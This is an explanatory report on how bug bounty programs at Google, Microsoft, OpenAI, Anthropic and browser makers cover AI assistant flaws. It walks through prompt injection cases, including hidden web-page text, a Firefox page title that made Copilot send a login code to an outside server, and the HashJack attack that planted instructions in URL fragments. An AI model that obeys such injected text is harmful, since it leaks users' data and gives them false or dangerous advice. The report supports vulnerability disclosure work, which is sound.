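Three programs could receive a report about Gemini on an Android phone. The AI program covers manipulation of the assistant, since Gemini's apps are in the flagship tier. The Mobile program covers ordinary faults in Google's Android apps, such as storing private data in a file that other apps can read. Faults in Android itself go to the Android and devices program.

The program that handles a report could greatly affect the reward. In March 2025, the Mobile program offered up to $75,000 for remote theft of sensitive data from its most important apps, which included Gmail and the Google search app but not a separate Gemini app. Most other apps that handle user data fell into a second tier with a limit of $37,500. The AI program pays at most $15,000 for data theft before multipliers.

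These figures exaggerate the gap for a typical prompt injection. The Mobile program reserves its highest rewards for data such as login credentials and treats message contents as low-impact. It also pays less when the victim has to follow a link. Still, if hidden text made Gemini reveal a login credential stored by a Google app, the finder could reasonably ask which table applied. Google's promise to handle bonuses from several programs internally should help, but the promise is in the Mobile rules, and the answer depends on how the different panels cooperate.

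### Chrome on iPhones

Chrome on iPhones uses WebKit, Apple's engine for displaying web pages, so Google can't fix a WebKit flaw alone. Under the March 2025 Chrome rules, a finder who didn't also report such a flaw to Apple might lose the reward. Google said it didn't want to pass the report on itself because the finder should be able to follow the fix and receive credit.

Google has kept much the same approach to outside components. The *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, updated in March 2026 by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says the team may ask finders to contact the maker of a faulty component directly. So Google forwards reports among its own programs, but the finder has to deal with Apple separately.

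WebKit will rarely cause a prompt injection. It displays the page, but Google's code selects what to pass to Gemini, and Google's servers run the model. Apple would need a report if, for instance, WebKit incorrectly indicated to the assistant that hidden text was visible. A problem that appears only on iPhones isn't necessarily caused by Apple, because Google may use different code for the assistant there than on other devices.

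### Payouts in 2025 and new rules in 2026

AI accounts for a small part of what Google pays outside researchers for vulnerability reports. Across all programs, Google paid over 700 researchers a record total of more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. The $430,000 it had paid for AI flaws by that October would be about 2.5% of the 2025 total, even if all of it was paid that year.

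The average reward at the Tokyo event was also lower than at a similar event for cloud products in June 2025, where Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. The cloud researchers may have found more serious problems, and the official limit for an AI abuse report was still $13,337 at the time of the Tokyo event, so these averages don't show that Google undervalues AI flaws.

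In May 2026 Google sharply cut its rewards for many Chrome flaws. It set a base reward of $500 for memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory), with more for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit. Researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. Google said that AI tools had made long reports easy to produce, while its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest repairs, so it wanted short reports with firm proof that a flaw existed. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

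Google partly reversed the cuts on October 13, a week after news that it had paused product reports in its open-source program. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google raised the base reward for memory flaws to $2,000. Google also introduced a $2,000 reward for every medium-severity flaw that doesn't involve memory safety, and rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs. The new amounts also apply to reports submitted after April 30 that Google hadn't finished evaluating.

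The new reward for medium-severity flaws is probably the most relevant change for Gemini's panel, since prompt injection doesn't depend on a memory error. But the demand for firm proof may be hard to meet. Chromium's guidance is to attach, whenever possible, a test file that reproduces the flaw on a local computer. A finder can attach a web page with hidden text, but the Gemini model that processes it runs on Google's servers and may not respond the same way twice.

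Whether Google's staff can reproduce a report could decide who gets paid. Under the March 2025 Chrome rules, a report that staff couldn't reproduce lost its priority, and a later report with a working demonstration could count as the first. Google could split the reward if a later report helped its engineers with an earlier one, but only if the earlier report was already usable. Someone who finds an intermittent flaw in the panel should therefore record how many times they tried the attack and how often it worked, so that Google's staff don't give up after a few failed attempts.

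## How does Microsoft define the scope of Copilot across its products?

Microsoft lists where people can use Copilot, its AI assistant, and groups these places by account type. A finder therefore first needs to know whether they tested with a personal account or one from an employer or school, whereas with Google they can usually start by asking whether the AI model is essential to the attack.

Copilot runs on its own website, in the Edge browser, in Windows and in phone apps. Organizations can also use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office programs such as Outlook and Word. Microsoft publishes a dated change history with the rules for its Copilot bounty. The history shows how the scope changed as the assistant was renamed and added to more products.

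### From Bing Chat to Copilot Mode

Microsoft opened the program in October 2023, when the assistant was still part of its Bing search engine. The initial scope covered AI features on bing.com, in Edge on Windows, and in the Start and Skype phone apps. The program took reports about both the consumer version, Bing Chat, and the business version, Bing Chat for Enterprise.

In April 2024 Microsoft changed the products on the list to Microsoft Copilot. By December, it was accepting reports about the Copilot website, Edge on Windows, the Copilot phone apps, Windows itself and Bing's AI-written search answers, which Microsoft called generative search. Start and Skype were no longer on the list. Finders still had to select the old name, "Bing", as the product in the reporting form.

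Microsoft added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram to the list in February 2025. eWeek also named copilot.ai and copilot.microsoft.com as additions, although the second had been in scope since at least December 2024. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research but warns that this promise does not bind third parties. Other companies own both messaging apps, so a researcher who tests Copilot inside WhatsApp, for example, also has to consider Meta's rules.

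In March 2025, Microsoft removed Bing generative search from the Copilot bounty program's list because its address now redirected to copilot.microsoft.com. This didn't narrow the scope at the time, since the Copilot website was already listed. But a product team can change a redirect without anyone updating the bounty rules, so a list of addresses can easily become outdated. Bing remained relevant to Copilot's security. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed authentication codes and company files. A month earlier, the program's list included neither Bing nor Microsoft 365 Copilot.

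The last new surface was Copilot Mode in Edge, which Microsoft added on October 27, 2025. A day later, Microsoft changed the rules of its separate Edge program to direct people who find AI flaws in Copilot Mode to the Copilot program. The change was useful because the Edge program's main test doesn't suit an assistant. The program pays only for flaws that don't also occur in Google's Chrome, which is built on Chromium, as Edge is. Chrome has Gemini instead of Copilot, so trying the same attack there would reveal little about where the fault lies.

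The two programs still differ in the platforms they cover. The Edge program covers the browser on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS, while the Copilot program lists Copilot in Edge only on Windows. If hidden text on a web page manipulated Copilot Mode on a Mac, the Edge rules would send the finder to the Copilot program, which doesn't list the Mac version.

### One browser panel, two kinds of account

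The split by account also dates from March 2025, when Microsoft told finders to use a personal account for research under the Copilot program. Microsoft later set up a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot program for work and school accounts. The table compares the surfaces in that program with those in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* as of May 2026.

| Surface | Personal account | Work or school account |
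|---|---|---|
| Website | copilot.microsoft.com and copilot.ai | m365.cloud.microsoft |
| Edge on Windows | Copilot, including Copilot Mode | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| iPhone and Android | Copilot app | Microsoft 365 Copilot app |
| Windows | Copilot app | Microsoft 365 Copilot app |
| Messaging apps | WhatsApp and Telegram | None |
| Office software | None | Excel, OneDrive, Outlook, PowerPoint, SharePoint, Teams and Word |

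Edge appears in both columns. If the hidden hotel text from the earlier example works on Copilot in Edge, the report falls under the Copilot program when the user is signed in with a personal account, and under the Microsoft 365 Copilot program when the user is signed in with a work account.

The split can reasonably be defended. An assistant signed in to a company account may be able to read the company's mail and files, so the harm could be greater, and some of the code is probably different. But the account shows only which version the finder tested, and the fault may lie elsewhere. If the hotel page works with both accounts, the finder should say so, because the two versions may share the faulty part.

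### What applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot now

The Microsoft 365 Copilot program ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and was open only to researchers invited to take part in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event. Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* listed no permanent program for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February, and Microsoft had not reopened the temporary one by May.

The closest permanent program is the *M365 Bounty Program*, which Microsoft revised on October 22, 2026. It covers the online versions of services such as Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, but not their phone apps. Its rules don't mention Copilot, and its award table has no category for manipulating an AI model.

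A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot may still qualify if it harms one of the listed services. Microsoft accepts flaws in supporting resources that are essential to a service, even if those resources are not listed. If a prompt injection made Copilot send private mail from Outlook Online to an attacker, the finder could reasonably report it as information disclosure.

It is harder to tell which program covers Copilot in Word. The M365 list doesn't include Word, Excel or PowerPoint. During the live event, Microsoft directed reports of flaws in the Microsoft 365 applications themselves to another program, Microsoft 365 Insider, but that may not cover faults in Copilot's servers, since those aren't faults in Word.

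In such cases, Microsoft falls back on its Standard Award Policy, which covers its domains and cloud services when no specialized program offers more. The flaw must be rated critical or important, the two highest levels on Microsoft's severity scale. It must also let an attacker obtain information, gain extra permissions, run code remotely or impersonate someone. The leaked Outlook mail would meet the second condition. A misleading summary in Word might count as impersonation if it appeared to come from a trusted colleague, but probably not if it was just wrong.

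An outsider who finds a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot can earn a reward, but has to estimate the amount from rules written for other services.

### How a report enters Microsoft

Finders don't have to know which program covers a vulnerability before they report it. All reports go through the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) Researcher Portal, and Microsoft promises to route each one to the appropriate program. Microsoft still asks finders to name a program in its general terms, but they shouldn't lose the reward if they name the wrong one.

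As of May 2026, the form had a product label for "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs." Microsoft also asked for a description of the attack and for the conversation ID, a code that Copilot displays when the user types a short command. The ID should help engineers find the exchange in which the attack worked. If an attack succeeds only occasionally, they may then be able to examine one success even if they can't produce another. But an ID from the Edge panel won't show whether the phone app is also vulnerable.

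Before filing a security report, participants in the live event also had to press the thumbs-down button below Copilot's answer and enter the conversation ID in the feedback box, marked as an MSRC report. They then included the same ID in the security report, which linked the product's feedback system to the security team's case. Google keeps the two separate. Microsoft also accepts content issues through the Researcher Portal, where the finder selects "AI derived harm," but it doesn't pay for them.

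Microsoft says its first check of a report usually takes up to two business days. If the report passes, it receives a case number and a case manager, and engineers may spend up to two weeks trying to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity. They send flaws rated critical or important to a product team to fix. They close cases rated low or moderate without sending them for a fix, and the portal then shows the status "Complete."

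A finder could easily misread that status to mean that Microsoft has repaired the flaw. Microsoft also began paying for moderate flaws under its Copilot program in February 2025, so a finder could receive money for a flaw with that status even though Microsoft had no immediate plan to fix it.

If a report qualifies under several programs, Microsoft pays only the highest available award. The finder of the Outlook leak would therefore not receive separate payments from the M365 program and the Standard Award Policy.

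### What the awards are worth

Since October 20, 2026, the amount has depended heavily on whether Microsoft considers the report "Complete" or "Not Complete." These labels describe the quality of the report, not the status of the case. Inference manipulation, the AI category in the table below, means making a model respond as an attacker wants, for example through prompt injection, without altering the model itself.

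| Program | Kind of flaw, if rated critical | Complete report | Incomplete report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $800 |
| M365 | Code injection | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| M365 | Information disclosure | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Standard Award Policy | Any eligible flaw | $5,000 | $500 |

In December 2024, the top award for inference manipulation in Copilot was $30,000, nearly four times today's amount. Even the weakest acceptable report of a critical case earned $12,000. Microsoft revised the awards several times between January and May 2025 and probably made the cut then, but the revision history doesn't include the new amounts or a reason.

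The comparison makes the long-term decline look steeper than it was. The program's maximum award at launch was $15,000. Microsoft raised the awards in November 2024, on the same day it temporarily increased some M365 awards for Zero Day Quest, so the $30,000 may have been partly a promotion for that event. Still, today's maximum award for reporting a way to manipulate Copilot is only a little over half the original $15,000.

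By May 2026, Microsoft offered more for conventional flaws in Copilot, with awards of up to $30,000 for code injection and up to $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure. This gives finders a reason to follow an attack through to its result. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so if a prompt injection exposes another user's data, the finder can argue for the higher information disclosure award.

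The award also depends on the product. In 2025, Microsoft added an AI award category to its program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, its business software and app-building tools. That program pays up to $30,000 for inference manipulation, according to 三村 (2026) in *Microsoft、Dynamics 365・Power Platformのバグ報奨金を最大6万ドルへ クロステナント脆弱性を重点評価*. Edge also had higher awards under the October 2025 rules, with up to $20,000 for information disclosure. The finder of a leak through Copilot Mode might therefore earn far more if the flaw was in the browser than if it was a prompt injection.

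### Why a complete report is difficult for an AI flaw

Microsoft (2026) requires a complete report to contain clear steps, the affected product and version, the conditions for the attack, and the attack's impact. The report must also include a minimal, reliable demonstration and a detailed technical analysis that explains the root cause as far as possible. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission. It may ask for more information later, but the finder's answers may not raise the award.

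Before October, Microsoft sorted reports into three quality levels. Its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defined a medium-quality report as one that had a reliable demonstration but lacked the detailed analysis of a high-quality report. In May 2026, a medium-quality report of critical inference manipulation in Copilot earned $5,000. The same report would now count as incomplete and earn $800. The best reports still earn $8,000.

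As with Gemini, an outsider can describe an attack on Copilot precisely but be unable to explain its cause without access to the vendor's servers. The phrase "as far as possible" should protect someone who cannot identify the cause, but Microsoft decides whether they could have done more. Reliability is also a problem, since an attack that rarely works can still reveal a serious flaw.

Microsoft has good reason to want better reports, because its engineers lose time over each missing detail. But Google's preference for short reports with firm proof suits server-side AI features better, since the vendor can see the logs and the code. Microsoft could get some of the same benefit by accepting a valid conversation ID and a recorded success rate as sufficient evidence when the finder cannot see the cause.

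### Flaws that remain outside the scope

Several of Microsoft's exclusions depend on the flaw's effect. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that harm only the attacker, and it doesn't normally pay for reports of a model that only pretends to run code or of an attack that reveals the system prompt. A finder may therefore have to show more than strange behavior. For example, if Copilot displays what looks like a list of private files, the finder needs to show that the files exist.

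Microsoft's rules of engagement allow researchers to create test accounts and show that one account can reach another's data, but forbid them to access data belonging to anyone else. Two accounts under the researcher's control are enough to prove a leak without exposing a real customer's data.

Other exclusions depend on who made the faulty part or how the attack works. During the live event, Microsoft excluded user-created agents with an insecure design. As of May 2026, it referred flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI and excluded attacks that required extensive or unlikely actions by the victim. The last exclusion could matter for an assistant that asks for confirmation before it acts. A victim seems likely to click a routine "continue" button but unlikely to copy a long command into another program.

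The broadest exclusion covers patterns or categories of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating a general defense. This is reasonable for a short period, since dozens of reports about the same known weakness would be of little use. But if nobody expects a complete solution to prompt injection, the investigation could continue indefinitely. Microsoft still lists inference manipulation among its paid categories, so it evidently doesn't apply the exclusion to all prompt injections, but a finder can't easily predict which ones it would cover.

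### Paying for flaws outside the named programs

In December 2025, Microsoft made all its online services eligible for bounties, which removes some of these uncertainties. The policy, which Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) calls "In Scope by Default", covers new services from the day of release. Before this change, Microsoft had to add each surface to a program before finders could rely on a reward, as it did with WhatsApp and Copilot Mode.

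A flaw in an outside component, including open-source code, qualifies if it affects one of those services. Microsoft announced awards for flaws rated critical, and its current Standard Award Policy also covers those rated important. Finders no longer need to show that Microsoft wrote the faulty component, which they often couldn't do.

Researchers have used the new policy, but it accounts for a small share of Microsoft's bounty payments. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had received more than 300 additional reports and paid more than $800,000 for them. That is about $2,700 per report. Across all its programs, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each, according to figures in Abdullahi's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*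 (2026). One would expect a baseline award to have a lower average, so finders still gain from having their report placed in a specialized program.

The default also covers only cloud services, because the Standard Award Policy doesn't apply to programs for software on users' own devices, such as Edge and Windows. An assistant panel uses both cloud and device code, so different rules can apply to different faults in it. For the Mac version of Copilot Mode, the default might cover a server fault, while a fault in the browser would have to meet the Edge program's conditions.

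Microsoft rewards a finder for a flaw in an outside component only if the finder has not already reported it to the component's maker and no outside bounty covers it. This avoids paying twice for the same flaw, but someone who quickly warns the maker could lose Microsoft's reward, which gives finders a reason to delay telling the company best able to fix it. Google's rule for Apple's browser engine gives finders the opposite incentive.

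Even when Microsoft clearly accepts a report, someone still has to find out how many products the flaw affects. Microsoft counts flaws largely by the fixes they need. The portal labels a second case a duplicate if it needs the same fix as an earlier one. If the same flaw appears in several products and each needs its own fix, Microsoft calls the cases variants and may pay up to ten awards.

For the hotel page, the finder should expect one award if a single change to shared server code protects Edge, the website and the phone app. If each product needs a separate repair, Microsoft could pay three awards. The finder can improve the odds of receiving more than one by testing all three products and reporting the results, but only Microsoft's engineers can establish how many repairs are necessary.

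## Who is responsible when the model comes from another company?

Microsoft tells finders to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, an instruction it kept when it revised its Copilot rules on October 20, 2026. Under the same rules, Microsoft accepts reports of flaws in outside components that are part of the service if the finder shows that they affect Copilot's security. A flaw in an OpenAI model inside Copilot could fall under either rule.

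The two rules are compatible if Microsoft takes reports about what the model does inside Copilot and OpenAI takes reports about the model itself. If hidden text on a web page makes Copilot send a user's email to a stranger, Microsoft should accept the report, even though an OpenAI model followed the text. A jailbreak that also works in ChatGPT would go to OpenAI. But Microsoft doesn't state this division, and a finder often can't tell which company's part failed. The instruction also mentions only OpenAI, so it doesn't cover models from other suppliers.

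### What each company can repair

As with the invented hotel page, a finder usually can't see whether the integrator labeled the hidden text as web content or passed it to the model as the user's own words.

Sometimes an outsider can't even tell which model a product uses. The AI Agent Index's entry on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, lists the model specifications as "unsure".

Perlego, an online textbook library, has a rule of thumb for outside services in general that a flaw should be reported to the company that makes the service if it also appears in other companies' integrations. This is a reasonable first test for AI features too, but it is less reliable for prompt injection, because models from different suppliers share the weakness and two integrators may have made the same mistake.

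The supplier can retrain the model to resist an attack or filter its inputs and outputs, which can protect every product that uses the model. The integrator usually can't retrain the model, but it decides what the model can read and do.

The browser company Brave has an assistant, Leo, that can visit websites for the user. Brave keeps this AI browsing in a separate profile, so the assistant can't use accounts that the user has logged into in the ordinary browser. A second model checks whether the assistant's proposed actions match the user's request. This model doesn't receive web pages directly, so a malicious page has less chance to mislead it. Brave also depends on its suppliers, since it chooses models trained to resist prompt injection, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It concedes that these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it.

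Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. The testers blamed a failure to treat outside content as untrusted, a problem an integrator can address in its own design.

Some of these repairs can start quickly. On May 13, 2026, Brave reported a prompt injection flaw in Tabstack, a Mozilla service for AI agents that use the web. Mozilla's engineers confirmed it the next day, according to Tabstack's *Hardening AI Web Agents*. They then made two changes, neither of which needed a new model. They required the agent to trace every value in its answer to a web page, a tool's result or the original task, and they added a check that runs before it finishes.

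But Brave's separate profile protects only Brave's users, so a new weakness in Claude Sonnet would still need a repair from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI is both a supplier and an integrator, because it builds its own models into ChatGPT and the Atlas browser. It has a security bounty for conventional vulnerabilities and, since March 25, 2026, a safety bounty for misuse and safety risks that may not meet the definition of a vulnerability. The teams behind the two programs triage safety reports together and may move a report from one program to the other, depending on its scope and who owns the problem.

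| Problem | Where OpenAI handles it |
|---|---|
| An attacker's text reliably hijacks a user's AI agent, including a browser agent, and makes it cause harm or leak sensitive data | Safety bounty |
| An OpenAI agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale | Safety bounty |
| An OpenAI agent does something else that could plausibly cause material harm | Safety bounty |
| A model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, or another flaw exposes OpenAI's proprietary information | Safety bounty |
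| Someone evades account bans, trust checks or controls on automated use | Safety bounty |
| Another flaw leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix | Safety bounty, case by case |
| A user reaches data or functions beyond their permissions | Security bounty |
| A jailbreak produces forbidden content | Occasional private campaigns |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the program covers Atlas, the programming tool Codex, and connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. It also covers integrations that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. For a hijacked agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. It pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if the report includes clear steps for reducing the risk.

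The list mostly concerns OpenAI's own products and property. If hidden text misleads an OpenAI model in another company's browser, the finder would probably have to repeat the attack in Atlas or ChatGPT to qualify for the safety bounty, or persuade OpenAI to accept the report under the case-by-case rule.

Someone who finds a jailbreak through Copilot and follows Microsoft's instruction may have no bounty program to submit it to unless OpenAI is running a suitable private campaign.

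A finder should not assume that OpenAI will pass a report on to an integrator. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports flaws in other companies' software, but it applies to flaws that OpenAI discovers itself.

### Anthropic's channels

Anthropic runs a public bug bounty on the platform HackerOne. The bounty has replaced a separate disclosure program and, as of May 2026, covered only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks finders to email problems with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks, to a separate address instead.

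Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different email address for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a web form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Anthropic also has a paid program for biological jailbreaks and an unpaid one for cyberattack jailbreaks.

The rules of Anthropic's public bounty don't mention indirect prompt injection by name. If hidden text exploited a fault in Claude Code's permission checks, the report would be in scope because the fault is in Anthropic's code. But Anthropic warns that it is working on a broader repair of those checks and may close such reports as duplicates. If Claude simply followed the hidden text, Anthropic might treat that as a problem with the model's responses. OpenAI's category for hijacked agents is much clearer.

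Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI about flaws that involve other companies. It excludes systems that third parties own or operate from its disclosure policy, and asks finders to send a separate report to each affected AI organization. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic may share a report with third parties to get a flaw fixed. If a third party fixes the flaw and Anthropic coordinates the work, the finder may receive $100.

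Anthropic forbids people who find a vulnerability from telling third parties about it without its written confirmation, but promises never to restrict them from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services. Someone who can mislead Claude in both Anthropic's app and another company's browser should therefore be free to tell that company about the flaw in its browser.

### Companies that use outside models

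Most browser and search companies that use outside models publish little about what finders should do when the model may be at fault. The table compares guidance from Perplexity's *Where do I report security issues?*, Brave's announcement of AI browsing, Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, DuckDuckGo's *Contact us* and Apple's bounty guidelines. It also includes The Browser Company, which makes the Arc and Dia browsers and has more detailed rules.

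| Company | AI features in scope | Who receives the report | Guidance on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No scope stated | Perplexity's Security Center or disclosure program | None |
| Brave | AI browsing, at double the usual reward during early testing | Brave's bounty | None |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | No mention of AI features | Mozilla, through its Firefox bounty form | None on models; Mozilla may refuse to pay for flaws in outside software it doesn't bundle |
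| DuckDuckGo | No separate rule for AI | DuckDuckGo's program on HackerOne | None on security flaws |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI | Apple | Finders should report third-party software and services to their makers |
| The Browser Company | Prompt injections that automatically leak sensitive data or take unauthorized actions | The Browser Company | The company helps report third-party flaws but doesn't pay for them |

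The Browser Company's offer of help is useful to a finder who has no contacts at the supplier. But the company forbids finders to tell any third party about a flaw without its consent, even after a fix, so a finder who warns the supplier independently could risk losing the reward. Its rules also exclude attacks that show different content to the user and the assistant, such as those using invisible text. That would probably exclude the hidden text on the invented hotel page, unless the finder could persuade the company that a resulting data leak mattered more.

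Perplexity is the obvious first contact for a flaw in its Comet browser, since outsiders may not know which company supplied the model. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a prompt injection flaw that Brave found in Comet. Perplexity later said it had worked directly with Brave on the repair and had "a pretty robust bounty program", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity's help article mentions only a disclosure program, so a finder can't tell from it whether the company pays for reports. A published channel can also fail. According to SecurityWeek, Perplexity said that it couldn't open a report from the security firm SquareX and that SquareX hadn't answered its requests for access.

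Brave has dealt with a similar division of responsibility because its browser uses Google's Chromium code. Under older bounty rules, Brave referred most Chromium flaws to the Chromium team, with an exception for those it planned to fix itself. Brave could apply the same principle to models by paying for a model flaw whenever it can protect its users with its own change.

Mozilla's rules are especially hard to apply to the chatbot sidebar in Firefox. CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* explains that users can choose among Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Le Chat and Copilot. Each is essentially another company's website inside the browser. Under a separate bounty for its websites and services, Mozilla pays for some flaws in outside websites that it uses, but it sends all Firefox reports back to the Firefox program.

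Responsibility is easier to assign when a flaw clearly originates in Firefox. *CVE-2025-3035*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an error that leaked the title of one browser tab into a chatbot prompt in another, and lists it as a Firefox vulnerability.

DuckDuckGo offers its assistant, Duck.ai, on a website and in its own browser, and shows AI-written answers in its search results. It has one channel for security reports, so the finder doesn't have to choose among these products. DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and two open models hosted by another company, Tinfoil. OpenAI trained one of those, gpt-oss-120b, but Tinfoil runs it, so different companies could be responsible for retraining the model and filtering its answers.

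DuckDuckGo doesn't filter or modify the chat models' responses, and it leaves moderation to the suppliers. But it asks users to report illegal or harmful output, according to its *Online Safety Statement*, so users don't have to contact a supplier just because that supplier is responsible for moderation.

DuckDuckGo also removes personal information before it sends a prompt, and its suppliers agree to delete prompts and responses immediately after replying. This protects users, but a finder who writes only to the supplier can't expect it to look up the conversation. Smart Window, another AI feature in Firefox, creates a similar difficulty. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* explains that requests pass through a Mozilla server, which hides the user's browser and internet address from the AI service.

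Apple's position has become less clear now that it uses outside technology. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple built its latest models using the technology behind Gemini and is moving some AI work to Google Cloud. A finder should still start with Apple, because Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system even when it runs in Google's data centers. Apple has handled at least one report about its own models. In October 2025, researchers told Apple about prompt injection against its on-device model, according to AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques*. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reported that Apple was said to have fixed the flaws.

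### Who should have protected Firefox users?

A supplier and an integrator could each refer a finder to the other. The supplier might argue that the integrator gave the model too much access, and the integrator that the model should have ignored the attacker's text. Both could be partly right. Something similar happened with the Firefox sidebar, although Mozilla eventually made fixes.

When a user asked for a summary, Firefox sent the user's chosen chatbot a message containing the page's title and some of its text. The chatbot received the whole message as the user's own words. In *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, an entry on Mozilla's bug tracker, freddy passed on a complaint that this made prompt injection easy. Another participant, Ed Lee, asked whether people expected Firefox to keep the chatbot provider from being tricked. In reply, freddy asked whether the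 provider was doing anything to prevent it.

Participants initially thought that an attacker could do little more than play pranks. Another then showed that a page could make chatbots visit outside websites and save information in their memory of the user. Mozilla changed Firefox 148 to remove text that imitated the labels in Firefox's prompts. One contributor pointed out that this would not solve prompt injection, and recommended running the summaries outside the user's logged-in session to limit the harm.

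The German security company ERNW reported the same weakness to Mozilla on October 20, 2025, with a more serious demonstration. Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company's account of the case, describes how a malicious page title made Copilot find a login code in an email's subject line and send it to a server ERNW controlled. Mozilla and Microsoft discussed the problem. By the end of April 2026, Mozilla had limited the length of page titles in its prompts, but it didn't mention this fix in the report's discussion on its bug tracker. ERNW published its account in June, nearly eight months after its report.

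ERNW mainly blamed how the two products worked together. Chatbot providers check web pages and emails for attacks, but they assume that the user's message says what the user wants. Firefox broke that assumption by putting text from a stranger's web page in the message. Microsoft could have made Copilot ask before sending private data to an unfamiliar website, but it couldn't easily have known which words came from the page. Mozilla did know, so it could fix the problem more directly.

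Mozilla's limit on titles made the attack much less likely to work, but Firefox still put website text into the user's message. A more complete fix would need both companies, because Mozilla would have to send the text separately and the chatbot would have to accept it as outside material. Even then, the model might sometimes follow instructions in that text. Copilot also uses OpenAI's models, so a finder who started with Firefox and suspected the model could end up contacting OpenAI as a third company.

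### Whether to contact one company or both

The integrator is usually the easiest company to identify. It knows which model it used and what instructions it added, and it can withdraw a tool or restrict access to data while the supplier works on the model. Reporting to one company first also limits the number of people who know about an unfixed flaw.

The main risk is that the integrator will fix its own product without telling the supplier, which would leave other integrators vulnerable to the same flaw in the model. HackerOne favors coordinated disclosure partly because flaws in general-purpose AI can transfer between platforms. The integrator may also reject the report as the supplier's problem, or have no channel to receive it.

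A finder who reports to both companies at once doesn't have to rely on either to pass the report on, but two teams may spend time on a problem that only one can fix. The finder can also lose a reward under Microsoft's or The Browser Company's rules. Anthropic, by contrast, asks for separate reports.

If the finder has seen the flaw in only one product, it makes sense to start with the integrator, mention that the model may be at fault, and ask whether the integrator will inform the supplier. If the attack also works in the supplier's own app, it makes sense to write to both companies, because the supplier's users are at risk too. The finder should also tell the supplier about a suspected model flaw if the integrator rejects the report or doesn't answer.

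Integrators could offer finders help, as The Browser Company does, and also let them contact the model's supplier privately. Finders could then warn the company best able to fix the model without giving up a reward for showing how the flaw harmed the integrator's users.

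## What happened when one flaw was reported to three browser makers?

In the summer of 2025, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, found that a web address alone could mislead the AI assistants in three browsers. He reported the problem to Perplexity, Microsoft and Google within four weeks. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed it, but Google decided its assistant was working as intended. Most of what is known about the case comes from the timeline that Simonovich (2025) published in *HashJack* on November 25.

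A web address can end with a # sign followed by text, called a fragment. Browsers normally use the fragment to jump to a place on the page, and they don't send it to the website's server. But these three browsers gave their assistants the full address as context for the user's questions. An attacker could put instructions in the fragment of a link to a real bank's website, and the page would look normal because nobody had altered it. When the user asked about the page, the assistant might follow the attacker's instructions. The attack resembles the invented hotel page, except that the hidden text is in the address instead of the page.

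Simonovich tested six kinds of harm, including fake support numbers, false financial news and wrong drug doses. Five needed only text or a link in the assistant's answer and worked at least partly in all three browsers. In the sixth, the assistant sent the user's account details to the attacker. That worked only in Comet, whose assistant could open web addresses in the background.

| Effect | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
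|---|---|---|---|
| False or dangerous advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to an attacker's site | Yes | Yes, but Edge asked for confirmation before opening it | Yes, but Chrome often turned it into a Google search |
| User's data sent to the attacker | Yes | No | No |

The same instructions failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser and on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Simonovich said Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment, according to Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*. He did not explain why the instructions failed on Atlas.

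Claude for Chrome runs in the same browser as Gemini, so its result shows that Chrome doesn't automatically pass the fragment to every assistant. Simonovich blames both the models' weakness against prompt injection and the browser makers' decision to include the full address. Each company could reverse that decision in its own product without waiting for the others or for a new model.

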